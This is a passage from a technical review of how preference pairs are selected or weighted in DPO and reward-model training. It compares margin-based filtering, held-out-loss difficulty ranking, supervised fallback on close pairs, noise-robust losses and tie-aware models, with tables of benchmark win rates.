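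| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Anthropic's dataset | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Explicit margin, most positive | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Explicit margin, near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Explicit margin, most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
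| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Both margins combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Models trained on near-zero pairs did worse than those trained on random pairs in all six comparisons. The first two datasets had only 400 test prompts each, and three of the six differences are small enough to be due to the choice of prompts. The other three, including both on UltraFeedback, are too large for that. Deng and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the variation could also come from randomness in training.

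On UltraFeedback, training on the 2,000 pairs with the most negative explicit margins gave a win rate of 25.8%, far below the 82.9% from random pairs. The training loss fell about as fast on negative pairs as on positive ones, but stayed high on near-zero pairs. A language model can apparently learn a reversed preference easily, so a falling loss doesn't show that the labels are good. Filtering labelled data by the absolute size of the margin alone would also be a mistake, because it would group the best pairs with the worst.

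Large margins did not always help. On the Reddit summaries, training on the pairs with the largest implicit margins gave a win rate of 30.8%, well below the rate for pairs with margins near zero. On Anthropic's data, training on the pairs with the largest explicit margins worked no better than training on random pairs.

The near-zero group is also quite mixed. Deng and colleagues drew it at random from all pairs with a margin between −1 and 1, so it contains some labels that mildly conflict with the selector's scores, real ties like the running pair, and perhaps splits like the necklace pair. The experiment shows that this mixture is less useful than a random sample, but not which kind of pair makes it less useful.

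A third measure compares how much the prompt helps a language model predict each of the two responses. Pairs near zero on this measure gave 90.0% on Anthropic's data and 83.6% on UltraFeedback, slightly better than random pairs. 8B models trained on 6,000 such pairs also beat models trained on randomly selected pairs in three of four settings. The poor results for close pairs therefore hold only when "close" means close in reward.

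### How BeeS combines two margins

Deng and colleagues found that explicit and implicit margins were only weakly correlated. Many pairs with a large positive margin on one measure had a strongly negative margin on the other. Their method, BeeS, therefore looks for pairs on which both are large. It first converts each margin $m_i$ into a number between 0 and 1, after moving any margin outside the limits $L$ and $U$ to the nearest limit:

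$$p_i = \frac{\mathrm{clip}(m_i, L, U) - L}{U - L}$$

It then treats the two numbers as independent probabilities that the label is right and combines them with Bayes' rule:

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

The lower limit is −2, and the upper limit depends on the dataset. If the upper limit is 10, a margin of 7 becomes 0.75. Two margins of 7 together give 0.9, while margins of 7 and 1 give only 0.5. A margin of −2 or below becomes zero, which rules the pair out however large the other margin is. BeeS would reject the wrongly labelled example from Huang and colleagues because its implicit margin was strongly negative.

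With these limits, a margin of zero becomes 0.17, whereas the Bradley-Terry model would give 0.5. Two zero margins give about 0.04. The formula thus treats a tie as strong evidence that the label is wrong. This ranks close pairs near the bottom, as the designers want, but it is not a sensible estimate of probability.

The combination did well on all three datasets, with a large gain on the Reddit summaries. 8B models trained on 6,000 pairs selected by BeeS beat those trained on the full dataset in all four settings, by about 4 percentage points on the ordinary win rate and 1 to 4 points on the length-controlled version, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long responses. BeeS also helped when the model wrote new responses in each of three rounds and the responses with the highest and lowest reward model scores were paired. Training on 5,000 of the 20,000 pairs in each round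 gave higher final win rates than training on all of them. Evidently, many pairs with the widest gap under one reward model still have a small gap under another.

Training only on clear pairs is risky because the loss can keep falling as margins grow. When Deng and colleagues lowered $\beta$ to 0.01, which weakens the pull towards the reference model, models trained on 6,000 large-margin pairs sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text. In one run, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell from about −400 to −1,400, and that of the rejected ones from −600 to −4,600. The margin grew even though the model became less likely to write either response. A lower learning rate or a single pass through the data prevented the collapse. *ξ-DPO* (2026), a variant of DPO that reduces the weight of pairs whose gap is already wide, reports similar repetition on a dataset with small reward gaps when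 nearly all the wide-gap pairs keep their full weight.

### Removing the pairs with high held-out loss

Gao and colleagues measure a preference pair's difficulty by training models. They first recorded the step after which a model's implicit margin on the pair stayed above 0.4. Across 40 runs, four models learned 300 test pairs in a very consistent order. Checking every pair after every step takes a lot of compute, so Selective DPO uses a measure that needs less and has a correlation of about 0.93 with the recorded step.

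The method splits the dataset in half at random, trains one model on each half with DPO, and uses each model to calculate the loss on the half it has not seen. It does this for three different splits, which takes six models and as much training as three passes through the full dataset. Each pair's score is its average held-out loss. The developer then trains on the pairs with the lowest scores, from easy to hard.

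The gain of 9 to 16 points is in the ordinary win rate. In the length-controlled win rate, the gain was 12.0 points for Mistral-7B and 6.7 for Llama-3-8B. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. They also took the results for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper, so differences in training settings may explain part of the gain.

A better-controlled comparison supports the main finding. For four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the team chose the learning rate that worked best for ordinary DPO and used it for the easy pairs too. Training on the easy pairs still gave better results than ordinary DPO, both on UltraFeedback and on Argilla-7k, a smaller and cleaner dataset. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came mostly from leaving out the difficult pairs.

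But the pairs with the highest held-out loss are those whose labels the models confidently contradict, not near-ties. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero and rises above that only when the model prefers the rejected response, so near-ties fall somewhere in the middle of the ranking. If the models agree with 70% of labels, for example, removing the hardest half removes all the contradicted pairs as well as the pairs with the smallest positive margins. We can't tell from the experiment which of these groups did the harm.

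Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs are mostly beyond the model's ability rather than mislabelled. Their main evidence is that flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs did not help. This shows only that most of those labels were not wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping the whole group would correct them but make the other 70% wrong. The team ran this test on Argilla-7k, where errors are probably rarer, although hard pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback. In another test, on UltraFeedback, they flipped only the labels that a reward model classified as wrong. That improved ordinary DPO by less than one point, which is better evidence for their view, provided the reward model could find the errors.

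The examples Gao and colleagues print suggest that both explanations are partly right. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected response has an excited, childish voice, with much giggling and bouncing. In one of the three hardest pairs, the chosen response has much the same voice and the rejected response is simply "Yes." A model that has learned from the other pairs to avoid this voice will rank that rejected response well above the chosen one. Gao and colleagues consider two of the three hardest pairs mislabeled.

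Pairs about 60% of the way up the ranking look different. They include the sum of two very long numbers and a translation from Japanese into Filipino, and their labels are correct. Like the Sami pair, they are difficult because the model lacks knowledge. A developer who kept only the easiest half would discard them along with the errors.

### Model size and usable difficulty

If difficult pairs exceed a model's ability, a larger model should use more of them successfully. Gao and colleagues tested this by training three sizes of Qwen-2.5 on Argilla-7k, ordering the pairs from easy to hard, and fitting a curve to the win rate. The curve peaked after 64% of the data for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model.

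The result fits their explanation, but it also fits others. When training goes from easy to hard pairs, the model sees the harder pairs after more training, so a later peak may mean only that the larger model could train longer before it deteriorated. Repeating the test with random pairs, or with the same number of steps at every difficulty, would separate the effect of difficulty from that of training length. The three peaks also come from a single model family and a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, with a reward model as the judge. If the usable share kept rising at the same rate, a model of about 70 billion parameters could use all the pairs, but three points are far too few to support that forecast.

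Results for other selection methods are roughly consistent with an effect of model size. Compared with training on the full dataset, BeeS raised the length-controlled win rate by 6.5 points for Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.2 for the 14B model. The ordinary win rate rose by 5.5 and 2.9 points, respectively. Deng and colleagues didn't test larger models, and the other two studies didn't include any, so it is unclear whether filtering would help models as large as those leading developers train.

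The ranking of pairs by difficulty changes less with model size than the best cut-off does. Pairs that were easy for a small Qwen model were usually easy for a larger one, and implicit margins from 1B and 3B Llama models were strongly correlated. Gao and colleagues found that a 7B model benefited from a ranking made by a 3B model, although slightly less than from its own. A developer could therefore use a small model to rank the pairs but should choose the cut-off with the target model.

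### Keeping the smallest gaps

Qi and colleagues calculated implicit margins with LLaMA3-iterative-DPO, an existing model, and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. They used these pairs to train Tulu 3 8B with DPO and to train a 2B reward model. The DPO columns give the length-controlled and then the ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge. The last three columns give accuracy on RewardBench.

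| Dataset | DPO, random 10% | DPO, smallest 10% | DPO, all | Reward model, random 10% | Reward model, smallest 10% | Reward model, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 16.6 / 15.5 | 17.9 / 16.7 | 17.8 / 16.5 | 68.8 | 70.6 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 19.6 / 18.6 | 20.6 / 19.4 | 18.1 / 17.5 | 71.9 | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 17.5 / 17.5 | 18.4 / 19.5 | 18.4 / 16.8 | 70.2 | 73.3 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 18.6 / 18.1 | 19.9 / 19.4 | 18.7 / 17.9 | 73.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

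For DPO, the selected tenth beat the full dataset in seven of the eight comparisons and lost the other by 0.03 points. A random tenth also beat the full dataset in four of the eight, so random selection is the fairer baseline. The selected tenth beat it by between 0.8 and 2.0 points. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so no single difference is convincing. But the selected pairs did better than random ones on all four datasets, so selection probably has a small benefit.

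Reward models trained on the selected tenth did better than those trained on random pairs on every dataset, but better than those trained on the full data only on SHP. Their reasoning accuracy was lower than that of the full-data models in all four cases. On Skywork the gap was 22 points, but models trained on random pairs lost almost as much, so most of that loss came from having less data. On RLHFlow, models trained on the selected pairs scored nearly 6 points lower on reasoning than those trained on random pairs, so the choice of pairs itself reduced accuracy there.

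Longer responses explain some of the benefit. An implicit margin adds up differences over all the words in a response, and the selected responses were about 7% longer than average. A reward model trained on the longest pairs in the Skywork dataset reached 73.0% accuracy, so choosing by length gave a little over a quarter of the selected tenth's gain over random selection.

### Why the results conflict

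Selective DPO and the smallest-gap method rank pairs by essentially the same quantity, because held-out loss falls steadily as the implicit margin rises. Qi and colleagues keep the pairs with the smallest signed gaps. With the same selector, these would be the pairs that Gao and colleagues most want to remove.

Their selection may therefore contain hardly any close pairs. If the selector's rankings contradict more than 10% of the labels in a dataset, the lowest tenth consists entirely of pairs with negative gaps. That much disagreement is plausible, since Wang and colleagues found 25% in Anthropic's dataset. Qi and colleagues do not report how many of their selected pairs have negative gaps, and they do not test selecting the pairs with gaps closest to zero, so we can't tell whether their results apply to uncertain comparisons.

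The next table shows what each method would do with four of the earlier pairs, assuming that the implicit margins resemble the reward models' margins and that the selector disagrees with a quarter of the labels. In the address pair, the chosen response refuses to reveal a singer's home address.

| Pair | Margin | BeeS, largest 10% | Selective DPO, easiest 50% | Smallest gaps, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
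| Address | Very positive | Keeps | Keeps | Drops |
| Running | About zero | Drops | Drops | Drops |
| Study | Very negative | Drops | Drops | Keeps |
| Sami | Whatever the model happens to prefer | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

All three methods would drop the running pair. The disagreement is about pairs like the study pair, whose labels the selector contradicts, and experiments on such pairs conflict. On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues got 37.0% by training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins, compared with 82.9% for random pairs. On the same dataset, Qi and colleagues got slightly better results from the tenth of pairs with the lowest margins than from random pairs.

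The selectors probably explain much of this. Deng et al. and Gao et al. calculated implicit margins with models trained on part of the same dataset, so a negative margin means that a pair goes against the pattern in the rest of the dataset. Qi et al. used a selector that had learned its preferences beforehand, so a negative margin means only that the label goes against that model's preferences, and the label may still fit the rest of the dataset.

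One result from Deng and colleagues supports this explanation. On Anthropic's data, training on the pairs with the most negative margins under their own DPO-trained model cut the win rate by 52 points compared with training on random pairs. When Skywork, an outside reward model, was used to select the most negative pairs, the drop was less than 15 points. They suggest that the preferences were unfamiliar to Skywork. An outside model whose scores are only weakly related to which labels are wrong would select pairs closer to a random sample, and the win rates that Qi and colleagues report are close to those for random pairs.

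Their test of different selection sizes suggests that pairs with the very lowest gaps are still harmful. On SHP, a reward model trained on the lowest 5% scored only 62.8%, while the lowest 10% gave 70.6% and the lowest 15% gave 71.1%. Too little data probably isn't the cause, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and 6,000 pairs from UltraFeedback were enough to reach 73.3%. More likely, many of the lowest-gap pairs are mislabeled, and the pairs in the next few percent outweigh them.

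The studies also differ in model size and sample size. Deng and colleagues trained a 3B model on the most extreme 2–3% of pairs, while Qi and colleagues trained an 8B model on 10%. A more capable model might tolerate more bad labels, and a larger sample includes less extreme pairs. Settling the matter would require training one model on each tenth of UltraFeedback, once with the pairs ranked by a selector trained on that dataset and once with them ranked by an outside model.

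In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a baseline called SDPO, which they attribute to Gao and colleagues, did no better than random selection on most datasets. This is not good evidence against Selective DPO, because the baseline selects data differently. Qi and colleagues describe SDPO in their appendix as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low uncertainty in a reward model, whereas Gao and colleagues rank pairs by held-out loss and use no reward model in their selection. The baseline also kept only 10% of the data, while Selective DPO keeps half.

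### Better contrast or better answers

Large-margin pairs may also help because their chosen responses tend to be better, which is a separate matter from uncertainty. On a 1-to-10 scale, a pair with a gap of 6 must have a chosen response rated at least 7, while a pair with a gap of 1 could consist of a 3 and a 2. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen response is what limits DPO, and that a wide contrast helps mainly because it tends to come with a better chosen response.

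But this can't be the whole explanation, because Melikidze and colleagues found that pairs of two strong responses were worse for DPO than random pairs. A clean test would hold the chosen response fixed and vary only the rejected one. None of the three selection studies did this, so their results don't show how much of the benefit of large margins comes from each of reliable labels, contrast, and better answers.

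### Later tests

Some later work supports removing close and contradicted pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that low-margin pairs, and pairs whose rejected response scores higher, are common and harmful in the several preference datasets it examined. Filtering them out improved results across its models and benchmarks. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole prompts. It proves that a prompt produces small DPO gradients when the predicted preferences vary little between pairs of responses, and it selects prompts where they vary a lot.

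*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the basic comparison with ratings instead of a reward model. The researchers divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Results on both versions of AlpacaEval 2 improved as the gap widened. This is a useful confirmation because the ratings come with the dataset and involve no selector. The recorded label always follows the ratings, so the small-gap group contains no negative margins. The experiment therefore provides more specific evidence about close pairs than Selective DPO does, although the ratings can be wrong. Pang and colleagues propose a different way to train on close pairs, and don't conclude that developers should discard them.

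Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that pairs with medium influence were the most useful. They estimated each pair's influence by comparing the direction in which it pushes the model with the direction that would reduce the loss on a validation set. They divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training small models on each third. The loss on test pairs fell steadily only with the middle third. It rose with the lowest third, and with the highest third it fell at first and then rose, a sign of overfitting.

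Calculating influence took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs and a 1B model, so the team replaced it with two scores that are faster to compute, the implicit margin and the difference in loss between the current model and one trained on the validation set. They kept the pairs in the middle range of both scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, this left 64% of the pairs and raised the length-controlled win rate against the pre-DPO model from 78.4% to 87.1% on AlpacaEval's prompts. Training on a random 64% of the pairs gave 75.9%, and training on the discarded pairs gave 61.2%.

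The model had trained briefly on the data before the team calculated the margins, so most margins were probably positive and the middle ones moderately so, not close to zero. The result supports dropping contradicted pairs, as the other studies do, but suggests that the clearest pairs are not the best to train on. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a reward model on only the clearest tenth of Anthropic's data.

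### How much depends on the judge

Pang and colleagues also reran Selective DPO with the difficulty scores that Gao and colleagues released, and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table lists the length-controlled win rate first, then the ordinary win rate.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 9.4% / 16.8% | 8.9% / 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 5.1% / 4.7% | 3.9% / 5.5% |
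| Qwen-2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 2.4% / 3.6% | 3.1% / 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, Argilla-7k | 2.9% / 12.2% | 3.6% / 5.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its own responses | 19.5% / 20.3% | 3.3% / 1.1% |

Only the first row shows a large gain, and it disappears with the correction for length. In the last row, Selective DPO collapsed. Pang and colleagues, who tested it as a rival to their own method, say that methods like it are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, so a poor choice of settings may explain the collapse. Even so, the original gain of 9 to 16 points has not been easy to reproduce.

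The judge alone can change the results considerably. Gao and colleagues borrowed their DPO results from the same earlier project that produced the DPO models Pang and colleagues tested. The Llama model had a length-controlled win rate of 18.2% in the borrowed results, but only 9.4% when GPT-4.1 was the judge. For Mistral, the figures were 15.1% and 5.1%. These differences are larger than most of the gains the three selection studies report.

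Using models as judges also tends to favour filtering. A language model supplied UltraFeedback's ratings, and the judges in these studies are language models or reward models. If the judges share the rater's biases, removing pairs that go against the rater's general pattern will raise the win rate, whether those labels were errors or exceptions worth learning. In the earlier example with long and short answers, a filter that removed the minority's labels would appear to improve the results under any judge that scores long answers higher.

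Selective DPO does less well on tests with fixed answers, which avoid this problem. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO, and 14.5% after Selective DPO on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to answers in the wrong format and partly to the loss of mathematical examples, many of which count as difficult. When they kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, the score rose to 28.6%.

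## Keeping the close pairs but training on them differently

Close pairs may do harm because of how developers train on them. DPO uses one bit of information per pair and trains the model to widen the gap between the two responses, even when they are equally good. Some researchers therefore keep these pairs but either measure closeness in a way that separates real ties from gaps in the model's knowledge, or train on doubtful pairs with a different loss.

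### Clear to the judge but not to the model

A large explicit margin suggests that a label is reliable, and a small implicit margin suggests that the model has not yet learned the preference. Huang and colleagues combine the two in a score they call alignment potential:

$$M_{AP} = \big|r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big| - \big|\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big|$$

The first term is the size of the explicit margin and the second is that of the implicit margin. The running pair scores about zero because both margins are small. The address pair also scores low if the model already strongly favours the refusal. The Sami pair scores high, as long as the judge can assess Northern Sami. The score therefore favours pairs that differ clearly in quality but have a small implicit margin.

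A simpler score would subtract the signed margins, but it would rate the mislabelled pair from earlier, with margins of 6.2 and −5.5, far too highly. The question in that pair is what Zulu soldiers are called. The passage doesn't include the answer, so under the prompt's instructions the correct reply is "No answer", but a different reply is labelled as better. The signed score is $6.2 - (-5.5) = 11.7$, nearly seven times the average for the dataset. With absolute values it is $6.2 - 5.5 = 0.7$, below the average of about 1.3. When GPT-4 relabelled samples from the top tenth of pairs under each score, its labels matched the original ones more often for the pairs chosen by alignment potential.

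Because the score uses absolute values, it ignores whether the reward model and the language model prefer the same answer. If the reward model had been right and the language model confidently wrong, the score would still have been 0.7, although the language model would have had a lot to learn. The score also doesn't guard against wrong labels when the language model is undecided, because a wrong label with margins of 6.2 and 0 scores 6.2. Huang and colleagues prove that always training on the pair with the largest gap takes less than half as many steps as training on random pairs. But the gap in their theorem uses the true reward and keeps the signs, so a model's confident mistakes rank near the top.

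In the main test, the team kept 40% of the pairs, about 24,000, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on them. They used SimPO, a variant of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. Choosing the 40% by alignment potential rather than at random raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts drawn from people's conversations with chatbots, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting by either margin alone helped less.

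DPO's implicit margins are all zero before training, so the team calculated the second term from SimPO's scores, which measure how likely the model already is to produce each response, adjusted for length. The team also had to choose how heavily to weight the two margins. Random selection has no such setting, so tuning may explain some of the gain.

Another experiment tested how much the implicit margin adds. The team had the models rewrite prompts and answer them, then chose 10,000 of the new pairs either by explicit margin or by alignment potential. Choosing by alignment potential instead of explicit margin raised length-controlled win rates by 2.6 to 2.9 points for Llama, but by only 0.1 to 0.6 points for Gemma.

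### How DPO can make both responses less likely

The DPO loss depends only on how far apart the two log-probabilities move. In the earlier example, a rise of 4 and a fall of 6 gave a margin of 1, but falls of 5 and 15 would give the same margin and the same loss. In the second case, the model becomes less likely to write either response, and the lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse than both. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

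Similar responses seem especially prone to it. Suppose two responses are identical except for one word in the middle. The words before it have the same probability in both, so they cancel out of the loss, which then does nothing to keep them likely. The words after it appear in almost the same context in both responses, so training pushes their probabilities up and down at once. In the running example, both responses ask the user what they are looking for. Training on many pairs like this could make a model less likely to ask such questions.

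Pang and colleagues suggest that close pairs harm DPO because of displacement, but some of their own results count against this. In UltraFeedback, responses in pairs with similar ratings were on average less similar in wording, as measured by a text-embedding model, than those in pairs with a wide rating gap. Pang and colleagues suspect that the embedding model is at fault.

They also tried four existing remedies for displacement on Llama-3-8B. Three change the loss, and one filters out the pairs most likely to cause the problem. All four gave lower win rates on AlpacaEval 2 than ordinary DPO, although better settings might have helped. Displacement can also occur with large-margin pairs, since both log-probabilities fell when Deng and colleagues trained on such pairs with a low $\beta$.

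### Copying the chosen response

Besides the lower win rates that Pang and colleagues got from DPO on UltraFeedback's closest pairs, the training loss fell more slowly and the model ranked fewer pairs correctly. Their method, MixDPO, still uses these pairs, but not with DPO. It sorts the dataset from the widest rating gap to the narrowest and applies DPO until the gap falls below 0.5. On the 7,387 pairs that remain, it switches to supervised fine-tuning, which makes the chosen response more likely:

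$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\Delta) & \text{if the rating gap is at least } 0.5 \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{T}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the implicit margin and $T$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response. The second stage doesn't use the rejected response, so its loss doesn't reward lowering the probability of the chosen one.

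The next table adds MixDPO and Arena-Hard to the earlier comparison of ordinary DPO and Selective DPO, again with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The AlpacaEval 2 rows give the length-controlled win rate first, then the ordinary one.

| Model and benchmark | DPO | Selective DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 9.4% / 16.8% | 8.9% / 30.4% | 14.4% / 36.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 20.4% | 20.5% | 16.6% |
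| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 5.1% / 4.7% | 3.9% / 5.5% | 7.7% / 6.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2, but on Arena-Hard Llama's win rate was almost 4 points lower than with DPO. The gain also depended on measuring closeness by the ratings. When Pang and colleagues used a reward model's margins instead, Llama's length-controlled win rate was 7.1%, below that of ordinary DPO, although they also used a lower learning rate in that test.

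In MixDPO, a close comparison decides only which of two almost equally rated responses the model copies. These gains could therefore come entirely from training on the response text, so they don't show that close comparisons are informative. Running the second stage on the rejected responses from the same 7,387 pairs would test this. If the model improved just as much, the labels would be contributing nothing to the gains. The published ablations don't include this test.

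Other results suggest that the comparison matters little. Pang and colleagues trained models with DPO on 2,000 pairs whose two responses had identical ratings. Llama's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% to 2.7% when both responses were good and to 2.9% when both were bad. Mistral's rose slightly from 2.4%, to 4.2% with good pairs and 3.3% with bad ones. The supervised stage gave Llama a higher length-controlled win rate than dropping the closest pairs did, but not a higher ordinary win rate. Pang and colleagues say this stage counteracts DPO's tendency to make responses too long, and a model could probably learn to avoid excess length from other text too.

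But supervised training on chosen responses is not enough alone. Training Llama on all the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, with no DPO, gave a length-controlled win rate of only 0.3%. In MixDPO, the win rate fell from 14.4% at a threshold of 0.5 to 6.5% at 1 and 3.8% at 1.5. A short supervised stage after DPO seems to help, while a long one undoes DPO's gains.

A further test swapped the closest tenth of pairs with the next-closest tenth, using the closest for DPO and the next-closest for supervised training. The length-controlled win rate was 8.7%. This could mean that the closest pairs contain better text to copy, or that they make DPO less effective. The test changed the data for both kinds of training at once, so we can't tell which.

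### Losses that allow for wrong labels

A less drastic option is to keep the comparison but allow for a wrong label. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels are reversed at random, the conservative DPO (cDPO) loss is $(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)$, where $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ is the DPO loss with the recorded label and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ is the loss with the label reversed. This is the soft-label loss that Wang and colleagues used for reward models, applied to implicit margins.

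Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that this loss is biased, so even unlimited data would not lead to the model that clean labels would produce. Their robust DPO, or rDPO, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If 10% of labels are reversed ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) and a pair has an implicit margin of 1 in favour of the better response, the rDPO loss is 0.19 when the label is correct and 1.44 when it is reversed. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the average is 0.31, exactly the ordinary DPO loss for the correct label. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned model grows by a factor of at most about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. To reach the same guarantee as with clean labels, a developer would need about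 1.6 times as many pairs if 10% of labels were reversed, and 25 times as many if 40% were.

Real errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate $\varepsilon$ for each pair from the responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. With $p = \sigma(\Delta)$, the loss for their method, FA-DPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\log\big((1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big)$$

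The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two responses apart, assuming that $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and that the implicit margins equal the reward-model margins from earlier.

| Loss | Running pair (margin 0) | Study pair (−5.86) | Address pair (9.16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| cDPO | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| rDPO | 0.63 | 1.12 | 0.13 |
| FA-DPO | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

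rDPO is designed to handle wrong labels, but it increases the weight on every pair, including the study pair. It doesn't identify errors and depends on the correct labels to outweigh them. cDPO reduces every weight by the same amount, which moves the two responses in the address pair back together. Only FA-DPO gives almost no weight to the study pair, but it would do the same to a correctly labeled pair if the model strongly favored the rejected response.

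None of these corrections addresses real ties. If annotators split evenly on the pair in the running example and someone then reverses 10% of their labels, the split is still even, so there is no error to correct. FA-DPO can give a pair no weight by estimating $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, but it then treats the tie as a label flipped at random.

Xu and colleagues tested the losses by reversing labels in UltraFeedback and training Pythia-1B. With 40% reversed, the win rate against the model before DPO was 69.8% for FA-DPO, 67.1% for cDPO, 64.4% for ordinary DPO and 57.8% for rDPO. The test favoured FA-DPO because the reversals depended largely on response length, which FA-DPO used to estimate the reversals. The team had removed pairs with a rating gap of 0.5 or less before reversing labels, so the test doesn't cover the closest pairs. On the full dataset with its original labels, FA-DPO won 66.9%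 and ordinary DPO 67.0%.

Another way to reduce the influence of close pairs is to set lower target margins for them. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called γ-PO. The γ-PO loss, $-\log \sigma(\Delta - \gamma_i)$, has the same form as the adaptive margin loss for reward models, so a higher target $\gamma_i$ again gives a pair a larger gradient. The method sets higher targets for pairs that the model already separates widely and lower ones for the rest, and a penalty keeps the targets from differing too much. Adding γ-PO to SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.1 to 5.7 points across four models.

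γ-PO's gain probably doesn't come from handling bad labels better. For Mistral-7B, it raised the average score by 2.1 points with the original labels, but by only 1.4 points when Sun and colleagues reversed 10% of them and 1.6 points when they reversed 20%. Mistral's targets also ranged only from about 0.23 to 0.28, which changes a pair's gradient weight by at most about 0.01.

### Penalising uncertain responses

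A separate estimate of uncertainty could also decide how much a pair counts. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained five small reward models on Anthropic's data and measured how much they disagreed about each response. Writing $u_w$ and $u_l$ for the uncertainty about the chosen and rejected responses, their simplest loss is

$$-\log \sigma(\Delta + u_w - u_l)$$

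Uncertainty about the chosen response lowers the pair's weight, and uncertainty about the rejected one raises it, so equal uncertainties cancel and the pair gets its ordinary weight. To avoid this cancellation, Houliston and colleagues multiply each implicit reward by $e^{u/\tau}$, where $u$ is the response's uncertainty and $\tau$ controls the strength of the penalty. This works like a higher $\beta$ for uncertain responses, so the first updates are larger, but the loss levels off after a smaller change in the model.

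With GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), the best multiplicative version earned an average reward of 0.099 on 500 test prompts, clearly higher than the 0.021 for the best additive version and −0.001 for DPO. The standard errors were about 0.01. But the reward models that supplied the uncertainties also scored the results, so the trained model may have learned to suit those particular reward models.

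Disagreement between reward models is also a questionable reason to discount a label. The models may disagree about the Sami pair because they handle Northern Sami poorly, while the annotator who labelled it is fluent. An active learner would request that label, and this method would then limit what the model learns from it.

### Recording a tie as a tie

Two responses that are about equally good can be labelled a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Bradley-Terry model in DPO with two older models that allow three outcomes. In one of them, by Rao and Kupper, a response wins only if its advantage is large enough for the judge to notice, which happens with probability $\sigma(\Delta - \alpha)$. This is the three-outcome version of the graded model that Afsharrad and colleagues used for reward models, with the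 same formula for a tie. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, so two equal responses tie half the time. As in the graded model, training pulls the margin of a tied pair towards zero.

In their translation experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic quality measure scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For Reddit summaries, they first trained a model with DPO and then, for each post, treated the pair with the smallest implicit margin as a tie.

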